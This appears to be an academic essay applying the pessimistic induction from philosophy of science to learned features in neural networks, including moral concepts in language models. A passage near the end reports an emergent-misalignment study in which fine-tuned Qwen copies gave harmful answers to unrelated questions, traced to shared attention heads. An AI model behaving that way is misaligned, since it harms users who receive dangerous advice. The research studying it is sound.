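Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems converge on a shared structure but reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. All the training data comes from human activity on Earth, so the structure may reflect human bodies, instruments and surroundings. Photographs and captions, for example, both record what people found worth recording, at the scale people see.

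Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter network, each on 10 million images. One copy was given ordinary photographs, another satellite images and the third microscope images of cells. Training made all three more brain-like, but the copy trained on ordinary photographs matched the human brain best in most regions. The other two matched mainly the early visual areas. The kind of data therefore affects which features a network learns, especially the more complex ones, as one would expect from Ramidi and Scharp's explanation.

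Even exact agreement wouldn't settle what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that similarity scores can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature activates for horses and also for cows seen in the dark. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark. Two networks that share the feature have the same activations on either reading, so a high similarity score doesn't show whether they both make a mistake. Testing what each network does with the feature would help more.

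### Low-level and high-level features

The evidence from vision suggests that low-level features, such as edges, persist more than high-level ones, such as types of object. Edge detectors recur in almost every image network. In Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, more computation improved the match to behaviour most and to the first visual areas least. Raugel and colleagues found that DINOv3 came to resemble the earliest visual areas quickly, but regions farther along the visual pathway only after much more training.

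A plausible reason is that nearly all images consist of patches separated by edges, whether they show a street, a field from above or a cell. Edge detectors are close to the most efficient way to describe such images, so almost any visual task favours the same low-level features. High-level features depend more on what the images show and on the network's task, which may allow several solutions. ImageNet evidently allows one that uses the object and another that uses the background.

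Low-level features also persist partly because of how the networks are designed. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, matched the brain fairly well even with random weights. Because that match exists before training, it can't be evidence that the networks learned something about the world.

Some high-level features also recur in networks of different design, including Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions, the broad categories common to pictures and captions, and the sentiment direction in language models. Whether a feature recurs may depend more on how coarse it is than on how high-level it is. For example, models that agree on what counts as a car can still disagree about which cars are most alike.

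Moral concepts are high-level, since no simple pattern in a picture or a sentence marks an act as harmful. A knife cutting skin may be surgery or assault, depending on who holds it and why. If moral concepts behave like visual ones, a coarse distinction between harming and helping should recur in most capable language models. Finer distinctions, such as when a lie is excusable, should depend more on the training data and vary more between models.

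Accurate image networks attended to the same things as people when researchers trained them to, but otherwise tended to drift away from what people attend to. Developers similarly train language models on human judgements about harm, so a moral feature may persist from one model to the next because developers keep rewarding it, rather than because a model needs it to predict text well.

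## What the cases show about the pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction for networks rests on the premise that many of the features behind the success of earlier models disappeared or were restructured in more capable ones. Some of the five cases support this premise better than others.

| Case | What changed | Grade of turnover | Success of the earlier model | Strength of the evidence |
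|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model during training | Detectors of grammatical categories became more important than detectors of word fragments | Mostly persistence and restructuring, with a few possible abandonments | At chance early on, then over 90% on verb agreement while features were still changing | Moderate, because crosscoders can report losses that never happened |
| Small and large language models | Different attention heads played the same roles; broad features may have split | Mostly relocation, some restructuring | Good on simple tasks | Good for persistence, weak for abandonment |
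| Sentiment | A direction in transformers took the place of one prominent unit in a recurrent network | Relocation, probably some restructuring | 92% of film reviews right | Good that a similar feature persisted, weaker that its content is the same |
| Chess in AlphaZero | Piece values approached the conventional ones; some human concepts became harder to read; new concepts appeared | Persistence and restructuring, one possible abandonment | Early checkpoints were weak | Strong for piece values, weak for losses, which rest on probes alone |
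| Image networks | Edge detectors recurred; the most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds | Persistence of simple features, unclear for complex ones | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet where the match to monkey brains was best | Strong for edges, moderate for the shift to backgrounds |

A feature would closely resemble phlogiston if it helped a successful model get its answers right, never tracked what it seemed to track, and had no counterpart in a better model. None of the five cases contains a clear example. Pythia's "-ans" detector tracked a real word ending, and Stockfish's imbalance score never contributed much to AlphaZero's evaluations. Image networks that rely on watermarks do succeed for the wrong reasons, but they are the more accurate networks, not the ones developers replaced.

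The cases therefore show that learned features are often restructured as models grow but very rarely abandoned. How much this matters for the pessimist's argument depends partly on objections that philosophers have raised against the original induction. Some of these objections are stronger for networks than for theories, and others are weaker.

### Incompatibility

Mary Hesse's argument for pessimism relies on conflict between theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, theories give conflicting answers about what the world is made of, so the answers can't all be true. By the principle of no privilege, our answer has no better claim to truth than the others. Hesse concluded that they must all be false.

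Two networks can use different features that both track something real, just as one botanist can identify trees by their leaves and another by their bark. A network that lacks a feature does not contradict one that has it, so Hesse's inference that what changes was false does not hold for features in general.

Networks' outputs can still contradict each other. AlphaZero's value output is in effect a forecast of the game's result, so if one checkpoint gives a position 0.6 and a later one gives it −0.3, they can't both be good forecasts. If researchers traced the difference to the checkpoints' features for threats, and the results of games from many such positions were closer to the later checkpoint's forecasts, they would have evidence that the older feature was mistaken, and not just that AlphaZero had dropped it. The probe results for AlphaZero can't provide this evidence.

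Whether two theories conflict also depends on when we count their terms as referring to the same thing. The encyclopedia notes that a pessimist would beg the question by adopting a theory of reference that makes radical changes of reference inevitable. A pessimist about features could make a similar mistake. If two features count as the same only when they respond identically to every input, hardly any feature will survive another thousand training steps, and the pessimist will be right by definition. For a fair comparison, researchers should choose a looser standard before they compare the models.

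The philosopher Kyle Stanford has proposed a version of the induction based on rival theories that nobody has thought of yet. Scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the accepted one did, so present theories probably have such rivals too. These rivals threaten present theories only if they are radically different from them. AlphaZero found plans that grandmasters had similarly failed to consider, but those plans built on familiar concepts.

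Psillos answers the principle of no privilege by arguing that a theory can earn a privilege through the evidence for it. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, thinks this may be the most serious objection to the induction, which discounts the evidence for present theories without considering it. No one would tell an astronomer to doubt that the planets orbit the sun just because Ptolemy thought they orbited the earth. Similarly, general relativity is less likely to be overturned than Aristotle's theory of crystalline spheres was, because the evidence for it is much better.

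This answer doesn't favor a feature merely because its model is new. Some realists, including William Newton-Smith, have argued that newer theories predict better because they are closer to the truth. The image networks give us reason not to assume the same of models, since the most accurate ones relied less on the object in the picture. Favoring a feature requires evidence about that feature, such as interventions that change the right answers or success under new conditions.

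AlphaZero's piece values have strong support, because three training runs and a separate analysis of game results all produced similar values. For many entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the only support is a label written by a language model. The record of how earlier features fared is then a large part of the available evidence, and the pessimist is entitled to use it.

### Base rates

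Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected that a long list of successful but false theories may show only that false theories were common. The encyclopedia gives an example in which one theory in 50 is true, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed. Most of the successful theories are false, but success is still good evidence of truth, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from 2 to 29 per cent.

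Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that the no-miracles argument makes the same mistake. They compare it to trusting a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in every 1,000 test positive, and only one of them is ill. Inferring that a successful theory is true without knowing how common true theories are is like assuming that a positive result means illness. Psillos defends the argument with cases in which one can properly ignore base rates, but *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* argues that these cases don't rescue it.

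The same arithmetic applies to features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 candidate features for a network to learn. Of these, 100 track something real and 900 are spurious, meaning that they reflect accidents of the training data, such as watermarks. Training keeps 90 per cent of the real features and 10 per cent of the spurious ones, because some accidents also help with prediction. The trained network has 90 real features and 90 spurious ones. In terms of odds:

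$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{spurious}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{100}{900}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=1$$

Half of the useful features are spurious, although usefulness is good evidence and multiplied the odds that a feature is real by nine.

A second network can help separate the first network's real features from its spurious ones. If it learns from data with different accidents, it will also learn 90 per cent of the first network's 90 real features (81), but only 10 per cent of its 90 spurious ones (9). Then 90 per cent of the features the networks share are real. But if both networks learn from the same data, the accidents that made spurious features useful to the first may also make them useful to the second. The table shows what happens if shared data makes the second network certain to learn some of the 90 spurious features, while the rest have the usual 10 per cent chance.

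| Spurious features that shared data lets through | Real features in both networks | Spurious features in both networks | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 20% | 81 | 25 | 76% |
| 50% | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| All | 81 | 90 | 47% |

In the last row, agreement between the networks is slightly worse evidence than the first network alone, because the second network missed nine real features but found all the spurious ones.

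The example also shows that the amount of turnover is a poor guide to whether the surviving features are real. When the networks are independent, the second lacks half of the first one's 180 useful features, and 81 of the 90 missing features are spurious. When shared data makes every spurious feature reappear in the second network, that network lacks only nine features, all of them real. The survivors are therefore more trustworthy in the case with more turnover. Looking only at the newer network doesn't help either. If it is independent, it also picks up some candidates that the first one missed, and it ends up with 90 real features and 90 spurious ones.

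In practice nobody knows how many candidate features are real. Magnus and Callender raise a similar problem for realists about scientific theories. They argue that realists who have independent grounds for thinking that many current theories are true don't need the no-miracles argument, while realists who lack such grounds can't use it without assuming what anti-realists deny.

In a few cases, researchers have independent grounds for judging whether a feature is real. In Othello, they can compute the true state of the board and check which of a model's useful features track it. They could use such games to test a method for finding real features before applying it to language. It is uncertain, though, how well a method tested on board games would work for concepts like approval or harm.

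In *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, Saatsi (2005) doubts that the base rate has a definite value. Calculating it would require counting all the theories that were neither true nor successful, and it is unclear whether these include every proposal published in a journal or only those of eminent scientists. He also thinks the realist's explanation of success shouldn't depend on how many theories happened to fail.

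The 1,000 candidates in the example have the same weakness, because a space with many dimensions contains infinitely many directions that a network might have used. But researchers can at least try to list the features that the first network actually uses, so they can study which of these a second network keeps even if nobody can say how many candidates the first one had.

### Models trained on shared data

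The networks in the five cases differ greatly in how independent they are of one another. Checkpoints from one training run are the least independent. The Pythia models of different sizes are more independent, but they train on the same text, and a quirk of that text could produce the same spurious feature in all of them. Language models from different companies also train largely on text from the same public web.

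The evidence on sentiment is somewhat better in this respect. The 2017 network learned from product reviews and the later transformers from much broader text, so a quirk of shopping language is unlikely to explain the feature in both. In vision, curve detectors appeared in networks trained on scenes as well as those trained on objects. Watermarks, by contrast, could help any network that learns from ImageNet.

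AlphaZero's training runs are the most useful comparison because each run generates its own games. Shared data can't explain why their piece values agree. But the runs shared a design and a training method, which may partly explain the agreement.

Researchers could test independence directly by training networks on data with different incidental features. One network could learn to detect cancer from one hospital's tissue, and a second from another hospital's tissue, which is stained differently. If both networks shared and used a feature, neither hospital's stain could explain it. Training many networks on copies of the same slides would not provide this check.

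Shared methods and data make agreement among networks weaker evidence about the world, but they strengthen the induction itself. Norton holds that an inductive inference needs background facts that justify carrying a pattern from one case to another. He cites the philosopher Elay Shech, who looked for such facts across the history of science and found none, because scientists' methods, circumstances and styles of explanation varied too much. Networks are far more alike. Nearly all of them learn through many small adjustments that reduce a measured error, and many share a design. An induction from one generation of networks to the next therefore has a better basis than Laudan's induction over several centuries of science.

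### Sampling and counting

A forecast based on past theories also needs a fair sample of them. Critics say Laudan chose his examples because they were successful and false. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, instead collected 124 theories and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 29 of the 40, had abandoned 6 and were debating 5. He concluded that this sample supports optimism, if it supports anything.

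A sample of theories compiled today probably leaves out many that scientists have forgotten. Similarly, a dictionary of features built from a finished model probably leaves out features that the model learned and then lost during training. Counting the accepted theories in the sample as true also assumes what the pessimist disputes.

Mizrahi also makes an argument in *Historical Inductions* that doesn't depend on his sample. Realists claim that success is usually a sign of truth, and a few exceptions can't refute this, just as a few healthy smokers can't refute the link between smoking and cancer. By the same reasoning, a few networks that rely on watermarks don't show that useful features are usually spurious, though they do show that usefulness alone doesn't establish that a feature is real.

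The studies of networks are not random samples either, and some of their methods favour finding that features persist, while others exaggerate how often they are lost. A better sample would draw features at random from an earlier model's dictionary before anyone looked at the later model, and would include features with no obvious interpretation.

Another group of objections relies on the growth of science. Seungbae Park argues that most successful theories date from the twentieth century and that most of their central terms still refer, by current standards. Ludwig Fahrbach estimates that scientific output doubles every 15 to 20 years, and that the theories on the pessimist's lists date from the period when scientists did the first 5 per cent of all scientific work. An optimist about networks could likewise point out that most networks ever trained are recent.

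Brad Wray replies that scientists could have made the same argument in 1950 or 1890, when most theories were also recent and still accepted, and that they later abandoned many of those theories. Psillos objects that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth at every date. Even if Psillos is right about science, the growing number of networks is weak evidence that their features will last, because thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model add almost no independent evidence and the newest features have had the least time to disappear.

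A high total of past losses can also be misleading. Saatsi explains a fallacy that the philosopher Marc Lange identified, using the example of a company whose ten-member board has changed members 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes may have been to a single seat, with the other nine members serving throughout. A new member who inferred from the total that most of the board would be gone within a year could therefore be wrong.

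In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries, a minority of unstable entries similarly accounted for most of the mismatches. Anyone building a monitoring tool around a feature should therefore ask how stable that kind of feature has been, instead of relying on an average for all features. Saatsi points out that the fallacy doesn't affect Laudan's challenge to the inference from success to truth, because that challenge involves no prediction.

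All these figures depend on being able to count theories or features. Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to say how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been, given how much it changed over time and varied between scientists. Features are no easier to count. If one dictionary divides a circle into 8 arcs and a larger one divides it into 16, a strict count could give 8 features lost and 16 gained, even though the model hasn't changed.

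Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by instead measuring how much of the earlier model's performance depended on features that the later model still has. Dividing one feature into many entries would then matter much less, because the entries would together account for the same correct answers.

### Selective realism

This measure is close to what selective realists care about. They accept that successful theories contained false parts, but argue that the parts responsible for the success were roughly right and that later theories kept them. Philip Kitcher calls these parts working posits and distinguishes them from posits that a theory merely presupposes. The optical ether may have been merely presupposed. In *Pessimistic Induction*, Roush (2012) reports the argument that it played no crucial role in the calculations that led to successful predictions. She adds that physicists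 at the time didn't know this, so we may not know which parts of our own theories contribute nothing to their success.

Researchers can find out which of a network's features contribute to its output by ablating them, without waiting for a successor. The evidence so far is mixed on whether such features survive. In the small transformers that lost in-context learning, only one of the two stages essential to it survived. Pythia's feature for regular plural nouns lost nearly all its effect on verb agreement, although narrower features may have taken over that role.

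Kyle Stanford has an objection to selective realism that applies even when the record seems to support it. Realists use present theories to decide both which parts of a past theory were true and which parts produced its success. He argues that an "impressive retrospective convergence" between the two judgements is therefore "virtually guaranteed", even if truth had nothing to do with success.

Some studies of networks are open to the same objection. Tigges and colleagues, for example, took the steps of their name-finding circuit from a fully trained model, so their scores were biased towards a procedure they already knew had survived.

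Psillos replies that historians can identify what made an old theory successful without considering what its successor kept. For example, Newton's theory of gravity accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein could identify the law of attraction as a source of that success without using general relativity, and he then showed that general relativity yields the law as a limiting case.

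This shows that the two questions can be separated, but not that separating them is usually easy. Historians know which theory won, and this may influence what they consider important. Norton thinks it can be hard to identify the indispensable parts of a theory even in retrospect, and gives Sadi Carnot's 1824 memoir on heat engines as an example.

Researchers can still run an old network, which gives them a better way to meet Stanford's objection. They could proceed as follows:

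1. Choose a task that the earlier model does well, and build a dictionary from that model's activations alone.
2. Ablate its features singly and in groups, with random directions as a control, and record which ones the model's success depends on.
3. Write down what each important feature responds to, and check the description on new inputs.
4. Only then look for counterparts in the later model, and test whether it uses them.
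5. Do the same for features that contributed little to the earlier model's success, and compare the survival rates.

Selective realism predicts that the working features will survive more often. If 70 of 100 working features survived and only 30 of 100 idle ones did, that would support selective realism, and hindsight could not have produced the difference. If 50 of each survived, survival would seem to have little to do with the work a feature did. Features in the two groups should appear equally often in the text, because rare features are harder to match between models.

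Existing studies have carried out parts of this test. Bayazit and colleagues measured a feature's effect separately at each checkpoint, but they built their dictionary from early and late checkpoints together. Chen and colleagues started from the small model's features, but they did not compare how well important and idle features survived.

The second step includes groups because one feature may serve as a backup for another. It is harder to decide which description of a working feature deserves the credit. Peter Vickers has proposed, for the corresponding problem with theories, that a hypothesis deserves no credit if it contributes only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough by itself. For example, caloric theorists assumed that heat was a material substance, but Psillos argues that their successful predictions needed only weaker assumptions.

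Researchers could apply the same rule to a network. If a feature appears to detect wheels, they could replace its activity with that of a feature for round shapes in general. If the network still recognises cars just as well, it was relying only on roundness, and the claim that it relied on wheels was too strong.

Vickers worries that one could keep weakening a hypothesis until only its mathematical structure remained. Structural realists such as John Worrall accept that outcome, and hold that we can learn from a theory how things are related but not what they are. Some of the comparisons between networks fit this view, because large models match each other more closely in which items they place near each other than in the exact distances between items.

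But the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that a purely structural claim is nearly empty, because any large enough collection of things can be arranged to fit the structure. Comparisons between networks have a similar problem, since a flexible enough map could match almost any two sets of activations. Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple maps and checking that the match disappears when they shuffle the inputs.

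Even a clear finding that working features survive would not show that they track something real. Psillos treats the move from survival to truth as a separate step, in which the realist argues that truth best explains the continuity between theories. Survival in networks has other good explanations, including inherited weights and shared training data. The survival test would therefore be most informative for two successful models that share neither inherited weights nor training data.

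## Moral concepts in language models

Few pairs of language models are that independent. Most models learn moral concepts from the same public text, and developers then train them to give answers that people find acceptable. Researchers have looked for moral features in models of different sizes and at different points in training, but no study seems to have followed a single moral feature through several generations of models.

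### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) described what they believed was the first "moral direction" in a transformer. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and recorded BERT's embedding of each question, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. The moral direction $m$ is the one along which these embeddings varied most. Any other phrase, with embedding $u$, then gets the score

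$$\text{score}(u)=u\cdot m$$

which they rescaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

They compared these scores with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 234 online participants, and found correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. The score also took some account of context:

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
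| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation among the embeddings, and it depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs that earlier work had placed at the positive end, the negative end or in between. When they used random verbs instead, the main direction correlated at most moderately with people's answers. So one has to know roughly what to look for to find the moral direction.

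They also didn't test whether BERT uses the direction. They used scores from the direction to filter text written by GPT-2, which made the text less toxic, but BERT only scored the text GPT-2 had written.

They found no clear single direction in another model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and took the contrast as a sign that better language models have better moral directions. But two models with different designs and training data are too few to show a trend, and the encoder may have spread the same information over several directions.

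### Moral features at different stages and sizes

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every thousand training steps up to step 36,000. The easier task was to distinguish sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy on this task passed 70 per cent at step 1,000. In the harder task, the action stayed the same and milder words changed its moral significance. For example, a girl lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. Accuracy on this task passed 70 per cent at about step 5,000.

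Even the probes for harder sentences might have relied on single words such as "humiliate". To check, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds of harder sentence and tested them on a fourth, which had almost none of the same contrasting words. In the finished model, the probes got 85 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent for a classifier based only on which words occurred. This ability formed between training steps 2,000 and 9,000 and then stayed about level. The order resembles the shift Bayazit and colleagues saw in grammar, from detectors of particular words towards detectors of more general categories.

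The stability is real but covers only a short part of training. By step 36,000 the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5 per cent of the eventual 2.2 trillion.

In a companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examines whether models tell different moral concerns apart. The paper uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop. The theory sorts moral concerns into six foundations, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation and measured the cosine similarity between the six resulting directions.

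| Training step | Average similarity of the six directions | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The six directions quickly developed a common component, then slowly diverged. The divergence could be mild restructuring, in which the model separates moral concerns it had at first partly merged. Model size made little difference. Across layers, the average similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.19 to 0.24 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

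However, this compares how the directions are arranged, which could stay the same even if each one came to track something slightly different. It is also unclear how precisely the probes identify each foundation. When Reblitz-Richardson rederived the larger model's directions from a different set of examples, the two versions of each foundation had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the two versions are related, but only weakly. The second set had only five examples per foundation, which probably explains part of the difference. Any comparison between models has to allow for this much disagreement within one model, just as comparisons of dictionaries have to allow for differences between random seeds.

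In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied models across a wider range of sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested seven base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the fine-tuned version of each. For five of the foundations, they computed a direction from short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every base model, every direction separated the relevant posts from others, with gaps of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The separation was strongest on average in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, so it doesn't simply grow with size.

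Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily as expected when the intervention was strengthened. Models across a tenfold range of sizes therefore have moral directions that can change their answers. But the directions were computed separately for each model, so these results don't show that "care" has the same content in a model with 7 billion parameters as in one with 70 billion.

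### Whether the features are specifically moral

The parts of a model that affect its moral answers may also affect its other judgements. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models and located the ten attention heads in each that most affected how the model completed phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They then tested the same heads on phrases about prudence (skipping a safety check), manners (interrupting a speaker), taste (an ugly mural) and evidence (an unjustified conclusion). Five people who didn't know the intended categories judged which standard each phrase involved.

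The heads contributed about as much to the other standards as to morality. Their share of the effect on moral phrases, divided by their share on the others, was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Without that word, the heads also contributed as much to phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. Removing these heads took away 37 to 39 per cent of the difference the models made between acceptable and unacceptable actions in a standard set of ethical scenarios, while removing ten random heads took away 1 to 3 per cent.

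The sparse autoencoder entries that had seemed to represent moral concepts mostly responded to the word "morally" itself. Labels such as "Virtue Ethics and Morality", which a language model gave to one of the entries for Pythia, may therefore be misleading.

The models can identify which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model gave the annotators' answer the highest probability at least 81 per cent of the time. But this information contributed little to the verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged a direction for the moral category at one layer in eight of the smaller models, and in seven of them this weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2 to 11 per cent.

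A general way of telling good from bad is therefore most of what persists from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and it may overlap with the sentiment direction. It might also account for some of the component shared by Reblitz-Richardson's six directions. That study compared these directions with ones for things like tense and topic, but did not rule out that moral sentences stand out because they are emotionally charged.

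This is like the wheel feature that turned out to respond to anything round. The ten heads respond to whether people would judge the thing described to be good or bad, so it would be a mistake to call them a detector of moral wrongness. A pessimist can fairly cite this case against hasty labels, but it involves no abandonment.

Models may also separate recognising harm from refusing to help with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found nearly perpendicular directions for the two in one OpenAI model.

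### How fine-tuning changes moral features

Yu and colleagues found the moral directions in base models, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't create them. But it changes how distinct they are, and the change varies by model family. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation for care rose by 0.35 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 70B, it hardly changed. After fine-tuning, steering along the directions had two to four times less effect in the Qwen models, but more effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

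If a researcher compared only the fine-tuned versions of two successive models and found that the care feature had weakened, the cause could be a change in the developer's methods rather than the model's growth. Comparing the base models as well would help to distinguish these causes.

Text that states moral rules outright doesn't necessarily strengthen moral features. In the first of the two OLMo studies, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Charles Darwin's prose. Probes then distinguished moral from neutral sentences with 74 or 75 per cent accuracy in all three. The copy trained on repeated statements was the easiest to disrupt with random noise in its activations, though the difference was small after correcting for the activations' overall size. The training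 was brief and used little text, so the results are better evidence about memorising slogans than about large-scale moral education.

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly well beyond the subject it was trained on, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of one Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All three then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Anna Soligo and colleagues had already found similar "misalignment directions" in separately fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same attention heads were responsible, and found that three heads were among the top five in every copy. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

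| Training data | Harmful answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the selected heads clearly matter. However, all three copies have 3 billion parameters and started from the same weights, so they may have inherited these heads. The result gives no reason to expect the same direction or heads in a larger model or in the next generation. Haseeb and Tahir also note that their direction, the average difference between harmful and harmless answers, may partly reflect style.

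### Moral answers and preferences

Far more research covers what models answer than what they encode, and the two don't always match. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), between 1 and 9 per cent of moral verdicts changed when models from five families reasoned before answering. Small changes to a scenario can have a larger effect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), telling the story from another perspective reversed 21 to 27 per cent of verdicts. Rewording a question doesn't change a model's weights, so a different answer is not in itself evidence that a feature has disappeared.

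With that caution, the answers show trends. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 actions from 0 to 4, such as copying a classmate's exam answers or joking with competitors about one's own company. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same actions. Most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

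This shows only that the models weighted the same concerns differently, though a pessimist could describe it as moral turnover. A model that rates disloyalty 1 out of 4 may still identify it well.

Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to resemble one another. This suggests that fine-tuning is partly responsible, but Kirgis had no way to test this. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives the idea some support, finding that a model adopts the stances in its supervised fine-tuning data and mostly keeps them. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed these stances little with the usual datasets, because the two answers seldom differ much in their values. Training on pairs that differed more could override the earlier stances.

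The best-known claim about convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen so that the following formula came as close as possible to the model's choices:

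$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\big((m_x-m_y)/s\big),\qquad s^2=v_x+v_y$$

The left side is the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better, and these models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models, which suggests that the models encode something like a ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether the same features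 encode the ranking in different models.

Convergence of this kind is poor evidence of moral truth. GPT-4o's utilities implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, which hardly anyone would accept as a moral truth. If later models' utilities implied the same ratio, the models would more likely have picked up the same quirk than discovered a moral truth.

The preferences may also be less stable and less important than the word "utility" suggests. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found no overall sign that models do better work when an outcome they rank highly is at stake.

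Models also don't converge equally on everything. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. The models largely agreed about which types of question they would rather answer, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models, and all 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement. For occupational tasks, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6. On those tasks, models tended to resemble others of similar capability, so some preferences seem to change with capability instead of just becoming clearer. Most of these preferences about work, however, have nothing to do with morality.

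### The history of human moral beliefs

The evidence from language models covers only a few years, but human moral history is much longer and has its own version of the pessimistic induction. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is too. The Romans, for instance, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people.

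Williams also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. A society's practices could be terribly wrong in many ways, and even if each is unlikely, it may be likely that at least one is real. With ten independent possibilities and a 10 per cent chance of each, the chance of at least one is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. Likewise, one could be fairly confident in each of a model's moral features and still expect some of them to be seriously mistaken.

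An optimist can read the same history as progress. The Romans were right to give up human sacrifice, and later societies were right to abolish slavery. If moral beliefs have improved, the latest ones deserve more trust than earlier ones. Psillos makes a similar argument for theories with better evidence. Williams accepts that there has been progress but thinks we can't tell how much remains to be made.

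The optimist's reading also has a weakness that resembles Stanford's objection to selective realism. We judge past societies by our present values, so history will tend to look like progress whether or not those values are correct. A Roman could have told a similar story that ended with Rome. To avoid this, the optimist needs reasons for moral change that people in the past could have recognised as good. Some such reasons existed in the case of slavery. Its defenders knew that pain and confinement were bad for people, and often denied or ignored what slavery did to the people they enslaved.

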